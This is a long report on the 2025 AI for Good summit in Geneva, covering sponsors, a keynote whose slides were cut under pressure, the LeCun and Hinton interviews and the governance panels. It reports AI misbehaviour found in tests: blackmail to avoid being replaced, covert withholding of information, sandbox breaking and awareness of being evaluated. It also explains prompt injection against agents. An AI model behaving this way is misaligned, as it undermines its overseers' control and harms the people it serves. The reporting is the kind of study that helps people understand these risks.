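# The AI for Good Global Summit 2025 in Geneva

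## Who ran the summit and who controlled its stage

The AI for Good Global Summit 2025 was a United Nations conference on artificial intelligence (AI), held from 8 to 11 July 2025 at Palexpo, Geneva's largest convention centre. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, organised it with 53 UN partners, and the Swiss government co-convened it. ITU has run AI for Good summits since 2017 to find useful applications of AI, build skills and technical standards, and advance AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and voluntary rules that steer how people develop and use the technology.

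The event included a trade fair. A United Nations report on the opening described more than 200 demonstrations across over 20,000 square metres of floor space, including a flying car and a water-quality monitor modelled on a fish.

### ITU and its powers

ITU was founded in 1865. Its members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. It coordinates the world's use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and it writes technical standards. A standard is an agreed specification or procedure, such as a method for compressing video so that any device can play it. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. For radio, however, ITU's member states negotiate a binding treaty, the Radio Regulations.

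The AI summit can bring people together, publish documents and launch projects, but it cannot oblige a state or a company to do anything. At the close, ITU (2025) listed a joint initiative on AI for food systems with three other UN bodies, a database of AI standards, two papers on detecting and labelling faked media, and a summary of the governance day by its two chairs. Any influence the summit has comes from the attention it attracts, so it matters who gets to speak on its main stage and what they are allowed to say there.

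### Theme, programme and attendance

ITU announced the summit on 6 February 2025 in a press release, *AI agents for good?* (2025). The theme was the arrival of AI agents and of powerful models that cost little to use. An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with little supervision. For example, it might write a program, test it and fix the errors. Many agents run on large language models, which are AI systems trained mainly to predict the next piece of text.

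ITU warned that these developments would make AI cheaper and more widely available but harder to regulate. It added that some prominent chief executives were predicting human-level AI, which would match people across nearly all intellectual tasks, within two to three years. Governments looked unready, as an ITU survey found that 55 per cent of member states had no national AI strategy and 85 per cent had no regulation specific to AI.

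Three other terms recur in the summit's debates. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Verification means checking, by tests or inspection, that an AI system does what its makers say it does.

In June, ITU's *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) set out the four days:

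- 8 and 9 July: the general programme of keynotes, with workshops and the exhibition alongside.
- 10 July: the AI Governance Dialogue, a day of panels and ministerial speeches that ended in the chairs' summary, known as the co-chairs' statement.
- 11 July: the main-stage day of the International AI Standards Exchange, the summit's strand on technical standards.

The advertised speakers included Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, and the head of Salesforce, Marc Benioff. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun were to appear by video link. The AI Governance Dialogue is separate from the similarly named Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 and which first met in July 2026.

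ITU counted over 11,000 participants from 169 countries across the summit and the WSIS+20 High-Level Event, a meeting at the same venue that followed up the UN's World Summit on the Information Society of two decades earlier. The summit's own attendance was therefore probably lower, though ITU's *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026* (2026) lists the same 11,000 under "2025 Summit in numbers" without mentioning the second event.

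According to the same slide, 79 per cent of participants came from developed countries and 21 per cent from developing ones. For 2024, ITU reported 75 and 25 per cent, on a total of just over 5,000. More people from developing countries probably came in 2025 than in 2024, but they made up a smaller share of participants. That decline is in tension with ITU's claim that the summits bring developing countries into the discussion of AI governance.

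### What sponsors paid for

ITU's *2025 AI for Good Global Summit Sponsorships Exhibition brochure* priced a diamond sponsorship at 250,000 Swiss francs (CHF). The package included a showcase on the Centre Stage, the summit's main stage, and a presentation on one of the smaller stages. It also included a welcome address at the speakers' reception, two seats at the governance lunch, one seat at a lunch for UN leaders, and help arranging up to three private meetings with other attendees. Gold sponsorship cost CHF 150,000 and did not include a Centre Stage slot. For CHF 130,000, a company could sponsor the gala dinner and speak to the guests for ten minutes about its use of AI. A two-hour workshop cost CHF 35,000. Ordinary entry was free, while a "Leaders Pass" for CHF 4,900 gave access to the dinner and a VIP lounge.

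The February announcement listed Microsoft as the only diamond sponsor and two government ministries, one South Korean and one Japanese, as the gold sponsors. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was among the networking and session partners. ITU was still recruiting sponsors, so the list may have grown by July.

Sponsorship went together with access to senior officials, but not necessarily with control over the summit's content. The programme ITU published for the invitation-only UN leaders' lunch on 8 July lists two Microsoft executives and one from LinkedIn, a Microsoft subsidiary, alongside dozens of senior officials from bodies such as the International Labour Organization and the Internet Governance Forum. The sponsorship packages include no say over anyone else's talk, and ITU kept the right to approve in advance the content of side events that sponsors ran before the summit.

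### The dispute over Abeba Birhane's keynote

ITU used its power over content on the first morning. In June it had advertised Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, as a featured speaker. Her talk, "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism", was scheduled for the Centre Stage on 8 July from 10:45 to 11:05. Technosolutionism is a critical term for the belief that technology can fix social and political problems.

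Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, a post on her laboratory's site, gives this account. Birhane sent an abstract more than a month ahead and her slides a week ahead. Two hours before the talk, without warning, organisers told her they had flagged it. She could either turn it into a fireside chat (an informal interview on stage) with no visuals or remove the items they objected to. She decided that part of the message was better than none, and went through the slides with them one by one. She removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes", but refused to remove a slide that called for "No AI for War Crimes". The organisers told her she would have to withdraw, then changed their minds about ten minutes later.

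Birhane said much more about companies when she spoke to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists at the summit itself. In her account, recorded in *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), the disputed slide carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted her to remove the slide or add hundreds of other logos so that it would not incriminate those particular firms. She also said that she had already dropped a slide linking Meta to illegal downloading of data. She thought the organisers relented because another speaker who was present suggested that she talk to The New York Times.

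The two accounts agree on the sequence and the outcome but leave out different details. The post does not mention the logos or the Meta slide, although it does accuse ITU of shielding Microsoft, Google and Meta from criticism. Months later, on the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Birhane added that three men, one of them a senior ITU official, had gone through the slides with her and warned her not to say the removed words on stage either. In this version, they asked her to replace "genocide" with "war".

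Her slides confirm the earlier wording. In *AI for social good*, Birhane (2025) published the deck as she showed it, and its text contains "war crimes" but not "genocide", "Gaza", "Palestine" or "Israel". On one slide she still wrote that companies which enable war crimes and retaliate against critics are not reliable stewards of social good. She says she also kept the slide with the logos.

The talk she gave was still critical, and much of it concerned bias, according to a transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025). Her main example was an Amsterdam algorithm for assessing welfare claims. The city left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, scored people on only 15 criteria and invited outside scrutiny, but it still had to halt the system. Birhane took this as evidence that careful design cannot fix software when the underlying problem is social. One failed system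 is weak evidence for such a general claim, though she also cited cases from India and Japan. She also argued that the whole chain of data behind AI is skewed, from the collection of training text to the filters that clean it. Those filters, she said, remove the language of racial and sexual minorities at higher rates.

She then said that Microsoft, the summit's top sponsor, advertised its work on rights and sustainability while partnering with governments that enable war crimes, and that people had lost their jobs for pointing this out. She said much the same of Google. She called on the UN to end its partnerships with the companies she had named, and asked governments to regulate cloud computing as a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses. She also thanked the summit for letting her speak, which she called "a good start". ITU again listed Microsoft as a diamond sponsor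 and Google as a networking partner for the 2026 summit.

She also writes in her post that the official recording lacks the first five or six minutes, and that the organisers never explained why. The transcript does begin mid-argument and covers about fourteen and a half minutes of a twenty-minute slot. Either a technical fault or a deliberate cut could have caused the gap, and no public evidence shows which.

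According to Coda Story, which ran a shortened version of Birhane's post, ITU told the press that all speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society. It did not deny demanding cuts. Birhane told the outlet that ITU had not contacted her since or apologized. On the podcast, she said that ITU had confirmed the story to journalists, but Coda Story did not report such a confirmation.

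Nearly all the evidence about what happened in that room therefore comes from one participant, Birhane. She named a possible witness, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who spoke next on the same stage, but none of these reports quotes Whittaker. Even so, the evidence seems solid that organisers reviewed Birhane's invited keynote at the last moment, made her appearance conditional on changes and got most of them. Birhane said so publicly within two days, the surviving slides match her account, and ITU did not contradict it when it had an easy opportunity.

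The organisers' motive is much less clear. Birhane thinks ITU was protecting big technology companies and its sponsors, which fits part of what they asked for. Of the five companies on the slide, Microsoft and Cisco were on the February sponsor list, but Amazon, Google and Palantir were not. Neither was Meta. The demand to remove Gaza, Palestine, Israel and "genocide" could plausibly have another source, because Israel is a member state of ITU and UN agencies tend to avoid accusing their members of crimes from their own platforms. The organisers also had reason to expect the subject to come up. A week before the summit, an open letter from AI scholars and human rights advocates, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, had urged the UN to stop lending legitimacy to firms involved in grave violations of international law. Caution about a member state and about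 named companies could both have played a part, but ITU's short reply gives no reason.

The episode is also only weak evidence of a general ban on criticising the industry. Birhane attacked the main sponsor by name on the main stage. Whittaker, a central organiser of a staff walkout at Google according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025 Speakers*, followed her with a session on the true cost of AI agents. None of the accounts mentions the organisers changing any other speaker's slides.

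ITU probably shaped the stage more by choosing whom to invite than by any editing. Birhane counted 82 Centre Stage speakers on the event website: 37 from industry, five from academia and three from civil society organisations. Industry was the largest group she identified, though not a majority. Academia and civil society together held about 10 per cent of the places, whereas academics and non-profit staff had made up 23 per cent of attendees in 2024, according to ITU.

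## What the speakers said about human-level AI, agents and robots

Before the summit, ITU gave top billing to "The Great AI Debate" between Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, which it promised as the opening event in *The United Nations’ leading event on AI is just 90 days away!* (2025). The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind nearly all current AI. LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist in July 2025. Hinton had left Google in 2023 and won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Hinton thinks there is a serious chance that AI will wipe out humanity, while LeCun thinks there is almost none.

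The planned debate between LeCun and Hinton did not happen. Instead, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed each of them by video, LeCun on 8 July and Hinton on 9 July. He told LeCun on stage that the plan for a debate "didn't work out" and gave no reason. The change probably helped Hinton a little, because he got to answer LeCun's case and LeCun had no turn to reply. Thompson put that case to Hinton in stronger terms than LeCun had used.

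### LeCun on what language models lack

LeCun said that large language models are useful but will not reach human-level AI by themselves. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he said they are not yet good enough at understanding the physical world, keeping a persistent memory, reasoning, or planning.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It runs the text through a fixed number of layers for each token, so a hard yes-or-no question gets as much computation as an easy one. People think longer about hard questions, mostly by imagining scenarios. LeCun wants systems that also search for an answer.

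The limit LeCun described applies to each token, not to the whole answer. Since 2024, companies have trained "reasoning models" that write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of intermediate steps does roughly 10,000 times as much computation as one that answers in a single token. LeCun thinks people do most of their thinking without writing anything down. He made an exception for mathematics and perhaps coding, which has turned out to be important to how well his argument has held up.

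His other argument was that by the age of four, a child has taken in as much information through vision as the biggest language models get from all public text. He has shown the calculation in other talks, though not in Geneva. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, which gives about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the size of the largest text collections. Much of what a child sees is repetition, so the comparison probably overstates how much there is to learn from it.

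An obvious response is to train a system to predict what happens next in a video. LeCun said that he had worked on this idea for almost 20 years and that predicting every pixel does not work. Too many details, such as the texture of a carpet, are unpredictable. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which works like this:

- An encoder, E, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, called a representation.
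- A predictor, P, takes the representation of the part it can see, x, and guesses the representation of a hidden or later part, y.
- Training reduces the distance between the guess and the real representation, ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖.

Because the system doesn't have to redraw the pixels, the encoder can drop unpredictable details. It could also give every video the same representation, which would make every prediction perfect but useless. Meta's researchers prevent this partly by computing the targets with a separate, slowly updated copy of the encoder.

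Meta had released an example the month before the summit. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then direct robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and put down objects. It predicted the outcomes of possible movements and chose the movement whose outcome was closest to a picture of the goal. This is real planning in an abstract representation, but the tasks were short and simple.

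LeCun had "no doubt" that machines would one day match or surpass people in nearly all domains, possibly within a decade. But he said it would take "no less than five years" to be "on a good path", and probably longer. Digital Watch summarized this as human-level AI within five to ten years, which is more confident than what he said.

### Can safety be built in?

LeCun expects future systems to be safe by construction. People would give a system an objective and guardrails, which limit what it may do. The system would predict the results of possible plans, reject those that break a guardrail and pick the best of the rest. He also expects progress to be gradual, with machines at the level of a rat or a cat coming first, which would give engineers time to learn.

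Such a system could still fail, for example if its designers wrote or trained the wrong guardrails, or if it wrongly predicted that a harmful plan was harmless. LeCun acknowledged that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thought it feasible.

He nevertheless compared the chance of an AI system doing something dangerous with the chance that your next jetliner will blow up. Thompson replied that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI has almost no regulatory structure. LeCun disagreed, saying that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs testing and official approval, and that chatbots have no such rules because their risk of major harm is small.

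Thompson had the stronger argument in this exchange. LeCun's regulated examples are narrow products, whereas the question was about systems that match people at nearly everything. Jetliners are safe because engineers have spent decades studying failures, as LeCun partly acknowledged, and nobody has a comparable record for human-level AI, which does not exist yet.

Even if one accepts the comparison, it is less comforting than it sounds, because a low risk per use can still add up to many incidents. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. If a billion people each used an AI system once a day, and it did something dangerous at that rate, there would be about 170 incidents a day, though most would presumably be small.

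LeCun said that his safe design would be very different from current language models, which have no built-in objectives of this kind. His reassurance about human-level AI therefore depends on his being right that language models will not reach that level first.

LeCun thought a bigger danger in the short term was that a few companies would control the AI assistants through which people get nearly all their information. He said many governments would see it as a threat to their culture and democracy if those companies were all on the US west coast or in China. He wanted a wide choice of assistants with different languages, values and political leanings, for the same reason that a democracy needs a varied press. In his view only open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, make this possible.

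Meta, LeCun's employer, was then the best-known American company releasing such models, so the argument suited its interests. Thompson asked whether openness also helped rivals, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had drawn on Meta's work. LeCun answered that ideas leak anyway, and that secrecy would mostly slow down the West. He proposed that countries train shared models, with each country keeping its own data and exchanging only the model's weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned.

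### Hinton on why AI might seek power

Hinton argued that an AI agent has to set itself subgoals to be useful, just as someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any goal. More power makes other goals easier to achieve, and an agent that someone switches off achieves nothing. He concluded that a capable agent will tend to seek power and try to survive, even if nobody designed it to. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), Hinton stressed that the systems would work out for themselves that they need to survive, rather than acting on instinct.

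I find this convincing as an account of a pressure and less so as a forecast.

Hinton added the condition "other things being equal", which may not hold. An agent could have learned to accept being switched off, or could care only about a narrow task. Whether developers can reliably train such limits into a very capable agent is the problem LeCun called unsolved.

Hinton cited as evidence a language model that decided to blackmail an engineer who was going to turn it off. He was almost certainly referring to tests that the AI company Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card (a safety report) for the model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. They showed it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its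 actions for its goals, and left it few options besides blackmailing the engineer or accepting replacement. In one version of the test, it tried blackmail 84 per cent of the time.

Anthropic followed this up in June with *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study of 16 models from several developers. Most of them resorted to blackmail at least some of the time, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs of the main scenario. In another experiment, it resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use. Hinton was right that nobody had trained the model to blackmail people, but he did not tell the audience that the engineer was fictional and the situation contrived.

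He also argued that digital minds may be a better form of intelligence because they can share what they learn. Developers can run many identical copies of a model, train each on different data and then average the changes to their weights. Hinton said the copies can share "trillions of bits" this way, while people have to use language, which he put at about 100 bits a sentence. If copies of a model with a trillion weights share one bit per weight, they exchange 10¹² bits, as much as 10 billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to say that many.

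These numbers measure the capacity of the channel, and much of the information sent through it is redundant. The method also works only between copies with the same structure. It is still useful despite these limits, and companies already use it to train large models. LeCun's plan for countries to pool their weights uses much the same mechanism, though he presented it as a way to protect national sovereignty.

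Thompson asked about Hinton's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe within 20 years, and Hinton confirmed that he meant AI killing everyone. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.1 per cent a year. Hinton called such numbers "gut feelings" and said there was no good way to estimate them. His record also gives some reason for caution, since he predicted in 2016 that AI would read most medical images within about five years and told Thompson that he had been wrong about the timing by roughly a factor of three.

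Hinton wanted an international effort to set up research institutes to study how to make AI benevolent. He said the most powerful systems would have to be benevolent so that they could control malicious ones, "because we won't be able to". He hoped the United States and China could at least cooperate on this, since each fears losing an arms race to the other. He also wanted companies that make custom chemicals or genetic material to check that they are not producing something dangerous.

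LeCun and Hinton both expect machines to surpass people, and both think that making them safe is an open research problem. They disagree about whether today's models will lead to such machines, and about what happens if researchers make no special effort on safety. LeCun assumes that engineers will solve the safety problem as part of building the machines, as they did with aircraft, while Hinton fears that the machines will arrive before it is solved.

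### How the arguments have held up

Events since July 2025 have weakened LeCun's claims about reasoning. Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. The proofs resolve a problem open since the late 1970s by showing that certain formulas are too complex to compute with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. They also show that a fixed amount of computation per token does not prevent very deep reasoning. They do not refute LeCun's view of everyday thought, because he had allowed that people think on paper when they do mathematics.

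Results on ARC-AGI-3 bear more directly on planning. This test requires a system to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. LeCun cannot easily dismiss these results because they come from games, since he had said that intelligence could be grounded in a virtual world as well as a physical one.

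Neither result shows whether a model understands the physical world well enough to run a household, for example, so LeCun may still be right about that. He also hedged by saying that whatever reaches human level will no longer deserve the name "language model". But his estimate of at least five years just to be on a good path now looks too long.

The evidence for Hinton's view is more mixed. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes later joint work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They found that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic covertly withheld or distorted information relevant to their tasks. This makes it harder to treat the blackmail result as a quirk of one model or scenario.

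However, some of this behaviour responds to engineering. Anthropic tested whether its models would use files or login details from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). LeCun could point to that drop, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

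LeCun and Hinton had a debate of sorts a few weeks after the summit. In August 2025, Hinton told CNN that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby were the only example he knew of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own proposal, and that the built-in guardrails should include empathy and submission to humans. By then they were arguing mostly about how to build in such drives and how likely people are to succeed.

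Neither LeCun nor Hinton has changed his basic position. In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company whose stated aim was to build systems with the four abilities he had listed in Geneva. Hinton argued for international cooperation at a conference in Shanghai in late July 2025, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* (2025). In April 2026, he compared AI to a fast car with no steering wheel and called on regulators to supply one, as UN News' *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer* (2026) reported.

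### Hasty adoption, agents and robots

In her opening address, which Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025) transcribes, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said that the biggest risk was "the race to embed AI everywhere" without understanding the effects, not AI eliminating the human race. One of her examples was an app that diagnosed livestock for farmers in West Africa. It kept getting the diagnosis wrong because its developers had trained it on foreign breeds, and the farmers gave up on it.

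The example shows that careless adoption does harm, but not that extinction is the smaller risk, and she offered no other argument for that ranking. She also described AI prototypes that had deceived their developers in tests to preserve their own objectives, and called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes. This fits rather poorly with her main claim. She also gave a doubtful figure, saying that 85 per cent of respondents to ITU's survey had no AI policy or strategy. In ITU's February announcement, that was the share without AI regulation. At the 2026 summit she told GZERO Media (2026) that both the warnings about AI and the opportunities "are real".

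Meredith Whittaker of Signal described a present danger of AI agents in a conversation with Kenneth Cukier of The Economist. Her example, in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025), is an agent that books a restaurant and tells your friends. To do this, it needs access to your calendar, browser, credit card, contacts and messages.

Signal encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, but an agent with deep access to the phone can read them on the screen or in the app. Phones and computers normally keep apps separate from one another and from the core of the operating system. Whittaker said agents break this "blood brain barrier". Agents are also vulnerable to a new kind of attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. For example, instructions hidden in a message about dinner could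 make the agent leak private data.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs had already disclosed a real example of this risk in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. The flaw could have let an attacker extract private data by sending a single email. Microsoft fixed it and said that no customers had been affected.

Whittaker told Cukier that she objected to how companies build agents, not to the whole idea. She asked for a way for developers to bar agents from their apps, for open versions that outside researchers can inspect, and for mathematical proof that critical components work as intended. Signal had already had to improvise a way to do the first in May 2025, when it used a copyright-protection setting to stop Microsoft's Recall feature from taking screenshots of its chats because Microsoft had given app developers no proper way to opt out.

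Two shorter sessions on 10 July dealt with testing and controlling AI behaviour, but there is little public record of them. At one, Apollo Research planned to demonstrate several of its tests for deceptive AI live, according to ITU's programme. ITU listed the session as in-person only, and Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) includes no report of it.

The same is true of a talk on "robot constitutions", which are written rules for what a robot may do. The published programme names no speaker, but ITU's description of the talk closely resembles Google DeepMind's *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet and colleagues, 2025). In that study, AI models wrote such rules from images of real places and hospital reports of injuries, then used them to judge whether an action was acceptable. With the best constitution, their judgements matched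 people's 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with rules written by humans. This is about as close as anyone at the summit came to showing LeCun's guardrails in practice.

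## What the AI Governance Dialogue discussed and produced

The AI Governance Dialogue occupied the summit's third day, 10 July 2025. Its chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, head of the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI. Several speakers made specific proposals for governing advanced AI, but the chairs' closing ten-point statement included hardly any of them.

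### Obstacles to putting principles into practice

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford opened by asking four panellists what stops governments from turning AI principles into policy. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance* (2025), the former Greek prime minister George Papandreou blamed rivalry between states and the growing power of technology giants, which he said dislike regulation. He proposed a fourth branch of government in which citizens would use AI to deliberate on laws.

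Artemis Seaford, who works on safety at a startup, said most companies want regulation but struggle with rules that are unpredictable or conflict across jurisdictions. She and Papandreou could both be right, since a company can want one clear rule and still lobby against a strict one. For known harms such as scams and sexual deepfakes, Seaford wanted governments to define what is unacceptable and who must prevent it, because many firms stand between the chip maker and the final customer. For uncertain dangers, such as AI killing everyone, she wanted bodies that share information with industry and keep revising policy.

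Xue Lan, a Chinese governance scholar, said that regulators tend to assume companies understand the risks of their own products, but that when his team asked, the companies did not know the risks either. He wanted AI safety to be "a safe zone" in which countries cooperate despite their other differences.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought scientific evidence could be the common ground. Her group had found that AI agents could fairly easily discover previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and could complete bug-hunting tasks worth tens of thousands of dollars. She expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near future. Such evidence can settle disagreements about facts, but it would not remove the obstacles Papandreou described, which are mostly conflicts of interest.

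### Binding rules or voluntary promises

After a panel on testing AI systems, five speakers discussed frontier AI with Sasha Rubel of Amazon Web Services. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, listed the risks as misuse, accidents, loss of human control, and social disruption, especially to jobs. On loss of control, he cited growing evidence that frontier systems tend to deceive people or evade oversight under certain conditions. He acknowledged that these systems would still struggle to copy themselves "in the wild", but thought precautions were justified even if the probability of catastrophe was low or unknown.

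Tse said there were more food safety rules for dumplings than rules for AI, and he called for binding rules for the most powerful systems. He offered two Chinese measures as models. Companies must register generative AI services with the government and pass safety assessments before releasing them to the public, and they must label AI-generated content. The assessments mostly check for prohibited content, including political content, so they would need substantial changes to detect the loss of control Tse described. He also wanted countries to agree on red lines, meaning outcomes that nobody should allow, and to derive risk thresholds and early warning signs from them.

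Chris Meserole had more faith in voluntary promises. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised to identify intolerable risks and plan how to manage them. Meserole said this approach suits dangers that could reach an extreme scale before anyone notices harm, such as AI that helps to make biological weapons or does AI research by itself. He wanted every frontier developer to publish its plan and then report regularly on how it carries the plan out. He also wanted formal standards to be developed much faster than the main international standard on AI management, which he thought had taken four or five years.

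Udbhav Tiwari of Signal replied that self-regulation had not worked for social media. He also said that model cards, the documents companies publish about new models, contain less information than they did a few years ago because the hype has made it riskier to admit faults. If he is right, this is a serious problem for Meserole's proposal, which depends on companies being candid about their own systems. Tiwari also disagreed with Tse, at least about priorities, and wanted to deal with present harms first, "rather than wondering whether AI will control Skynet three years from today".

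Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission defended legislation as a way to earn trust. The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk uses in an annex, which the EU can update faster than the law itself. The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models on the day of the panel. Heikkilä wanted follow-up checks on every initiative, including voluntary ones, to see whether its measures had been put into practice and how well they worked. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University asked for registration and identification of AI-generated content, models and agents, which he summed up as "ID, ID, ID". Acosta's *Governing advanced AI in practice* reports that Zhang also named competitive pressure to put innovation ahead of safety as an obstacle.

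### Open models from universities

The last morning panel was about access to AI. Mennatallah El-Assady of ETH Zurich described a language model that Swiss researchers had trained on more than 1,000 languages (transcript in Digital Watch, *Democratizing AI*, 2025). Many companies release only a model's weights, but the Swiss team planned to document every step so that others could repeat the work. It also planned to respect website owners who had opted out of AI training. *A language model built for the public good* (Meyer and Anchisi, 2025) reported that participants from about 50 open-model initiatives and organisations had previewed the model at a meeting in Geneva that week. Its makers released it as Apertus in September 2025.

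Mary-Anne Hartley, who develops medical AI, presented the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), in which partners donate computing power to research with a public purpose. Her group adapts general models to medicine, and doctors then test them and report where they fail in local conditions. Lawyers were about to test a similar model for the laws of war, developed with the International Committee of the Red Cross. A developer cannot withdraw an open model once others have downloaded it. None of the speakers discussed this drawback, which matters for governing powerful models.

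### The afternoon: officials from four countries

After a two-hour lunch for about 200 invited guests, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said in her keynote that more than 100 countries had no meaningful voice in global discussions of AI governance (transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue*, 2025). Her priorities were inclusion, capacity and standards.

Estonia's president, Alar Karis, spoke next. According to The Baltic Times' *Estonian president attending high-level information society summit in Geneva* (2025), he came to Geneva to give two speeches, on international cooperation and global regulation of AI and on AI Leap, Estonia's programme for AI in education. He had given the other speech that morning at the neighbouring UN meeting on the information society. Archbishop Balestrero delivered a Vatican message on human dignity and global digital inequality in the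 same afternoon session, according to the account of the presidential address in Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue*.

The day's sharpest differences came in a panel of officials, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How to make AI governance fit for purpose?* (2025). Jennifer Bachus, the acting head of the US State Department's digital policy bureau, said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". She said the United States would promote deregulation worldwide and would not accept other governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. She also accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and warned that they could use governance talks to strengthen their armies and surveillance. She said the United States would block such efforts and protect its chips from theft and misuse.

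Bachus did not name China, whose vice minister of industry, Shan Zhongde, was on the same panel. Shan listed risks such as leaked data, false output and lost jobs, and called for shared international standards, open-source development and cooperation through ITU. Xue's safe zone would be hard to create because the American government regarded the talks themselves as a possible security risk.

Lew Chuen Hong, who heads Singapore's digital regulator, argued for just enough guardrails to create trust. He said a light touch requires "extremely heavy lifting", and gave the example of Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing AI models that smaller countries can also use. Bouverot, the Dialogue's co-chair, said that at the Paris AI summit in February, France had deliberately focused on investment and projects, such as a coalition on sustainable AI, rather than on regulation. She welcomed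 Europe's stronger focus on innovation, but did not want Europe to dismantle all its rules.

Bachus and Bouverot both called for "multi-stakeholder" governance but meant different things. Bachus wanted the private sector to lead the process, whereas Bouverot listed researchers, companies, civil society and governments of small, medium and large countries. Both could accept a text that endorses multi-stakeholder governance without specifying who makes the decisions.

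The final panel was about unequal access. According to Digital Watch's *What policy levers can bridge the AI divide?* (2025), Lacina Kone of Smart Africa, an alliance of African states, said that 2.6 billion people had no internet connection. He thought the bigger problem in Africa, however, was that people did not use the networks they had, which he blamed on the price of data and devices, a lack of local content and poor online security. If he is right, programmes such as the Philippines' 17,000 free Wi-Fi sites can solve only part of the problem. Zimbabwe's minister, Tatenda Mavetera, said her government had given devices to all 6,000 of its agricultural advisers, with satellite connections for rural areas. Jurate Soviene, a Lithuanian regulator, suggested letting low-risk AI products regulate themselves and testing high-risk ones under supervision. These officials mostly wanted connections,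 skills and AI in their own languages, and said little about controlling frontier models.

### Ten points by two people

In Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025), in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*, the ten points fall into roughly four subjects:

- Participation and capacity (points 2, 4 and 5): all countries and groups should help to shape policy, with training, advice and money for those that need it.
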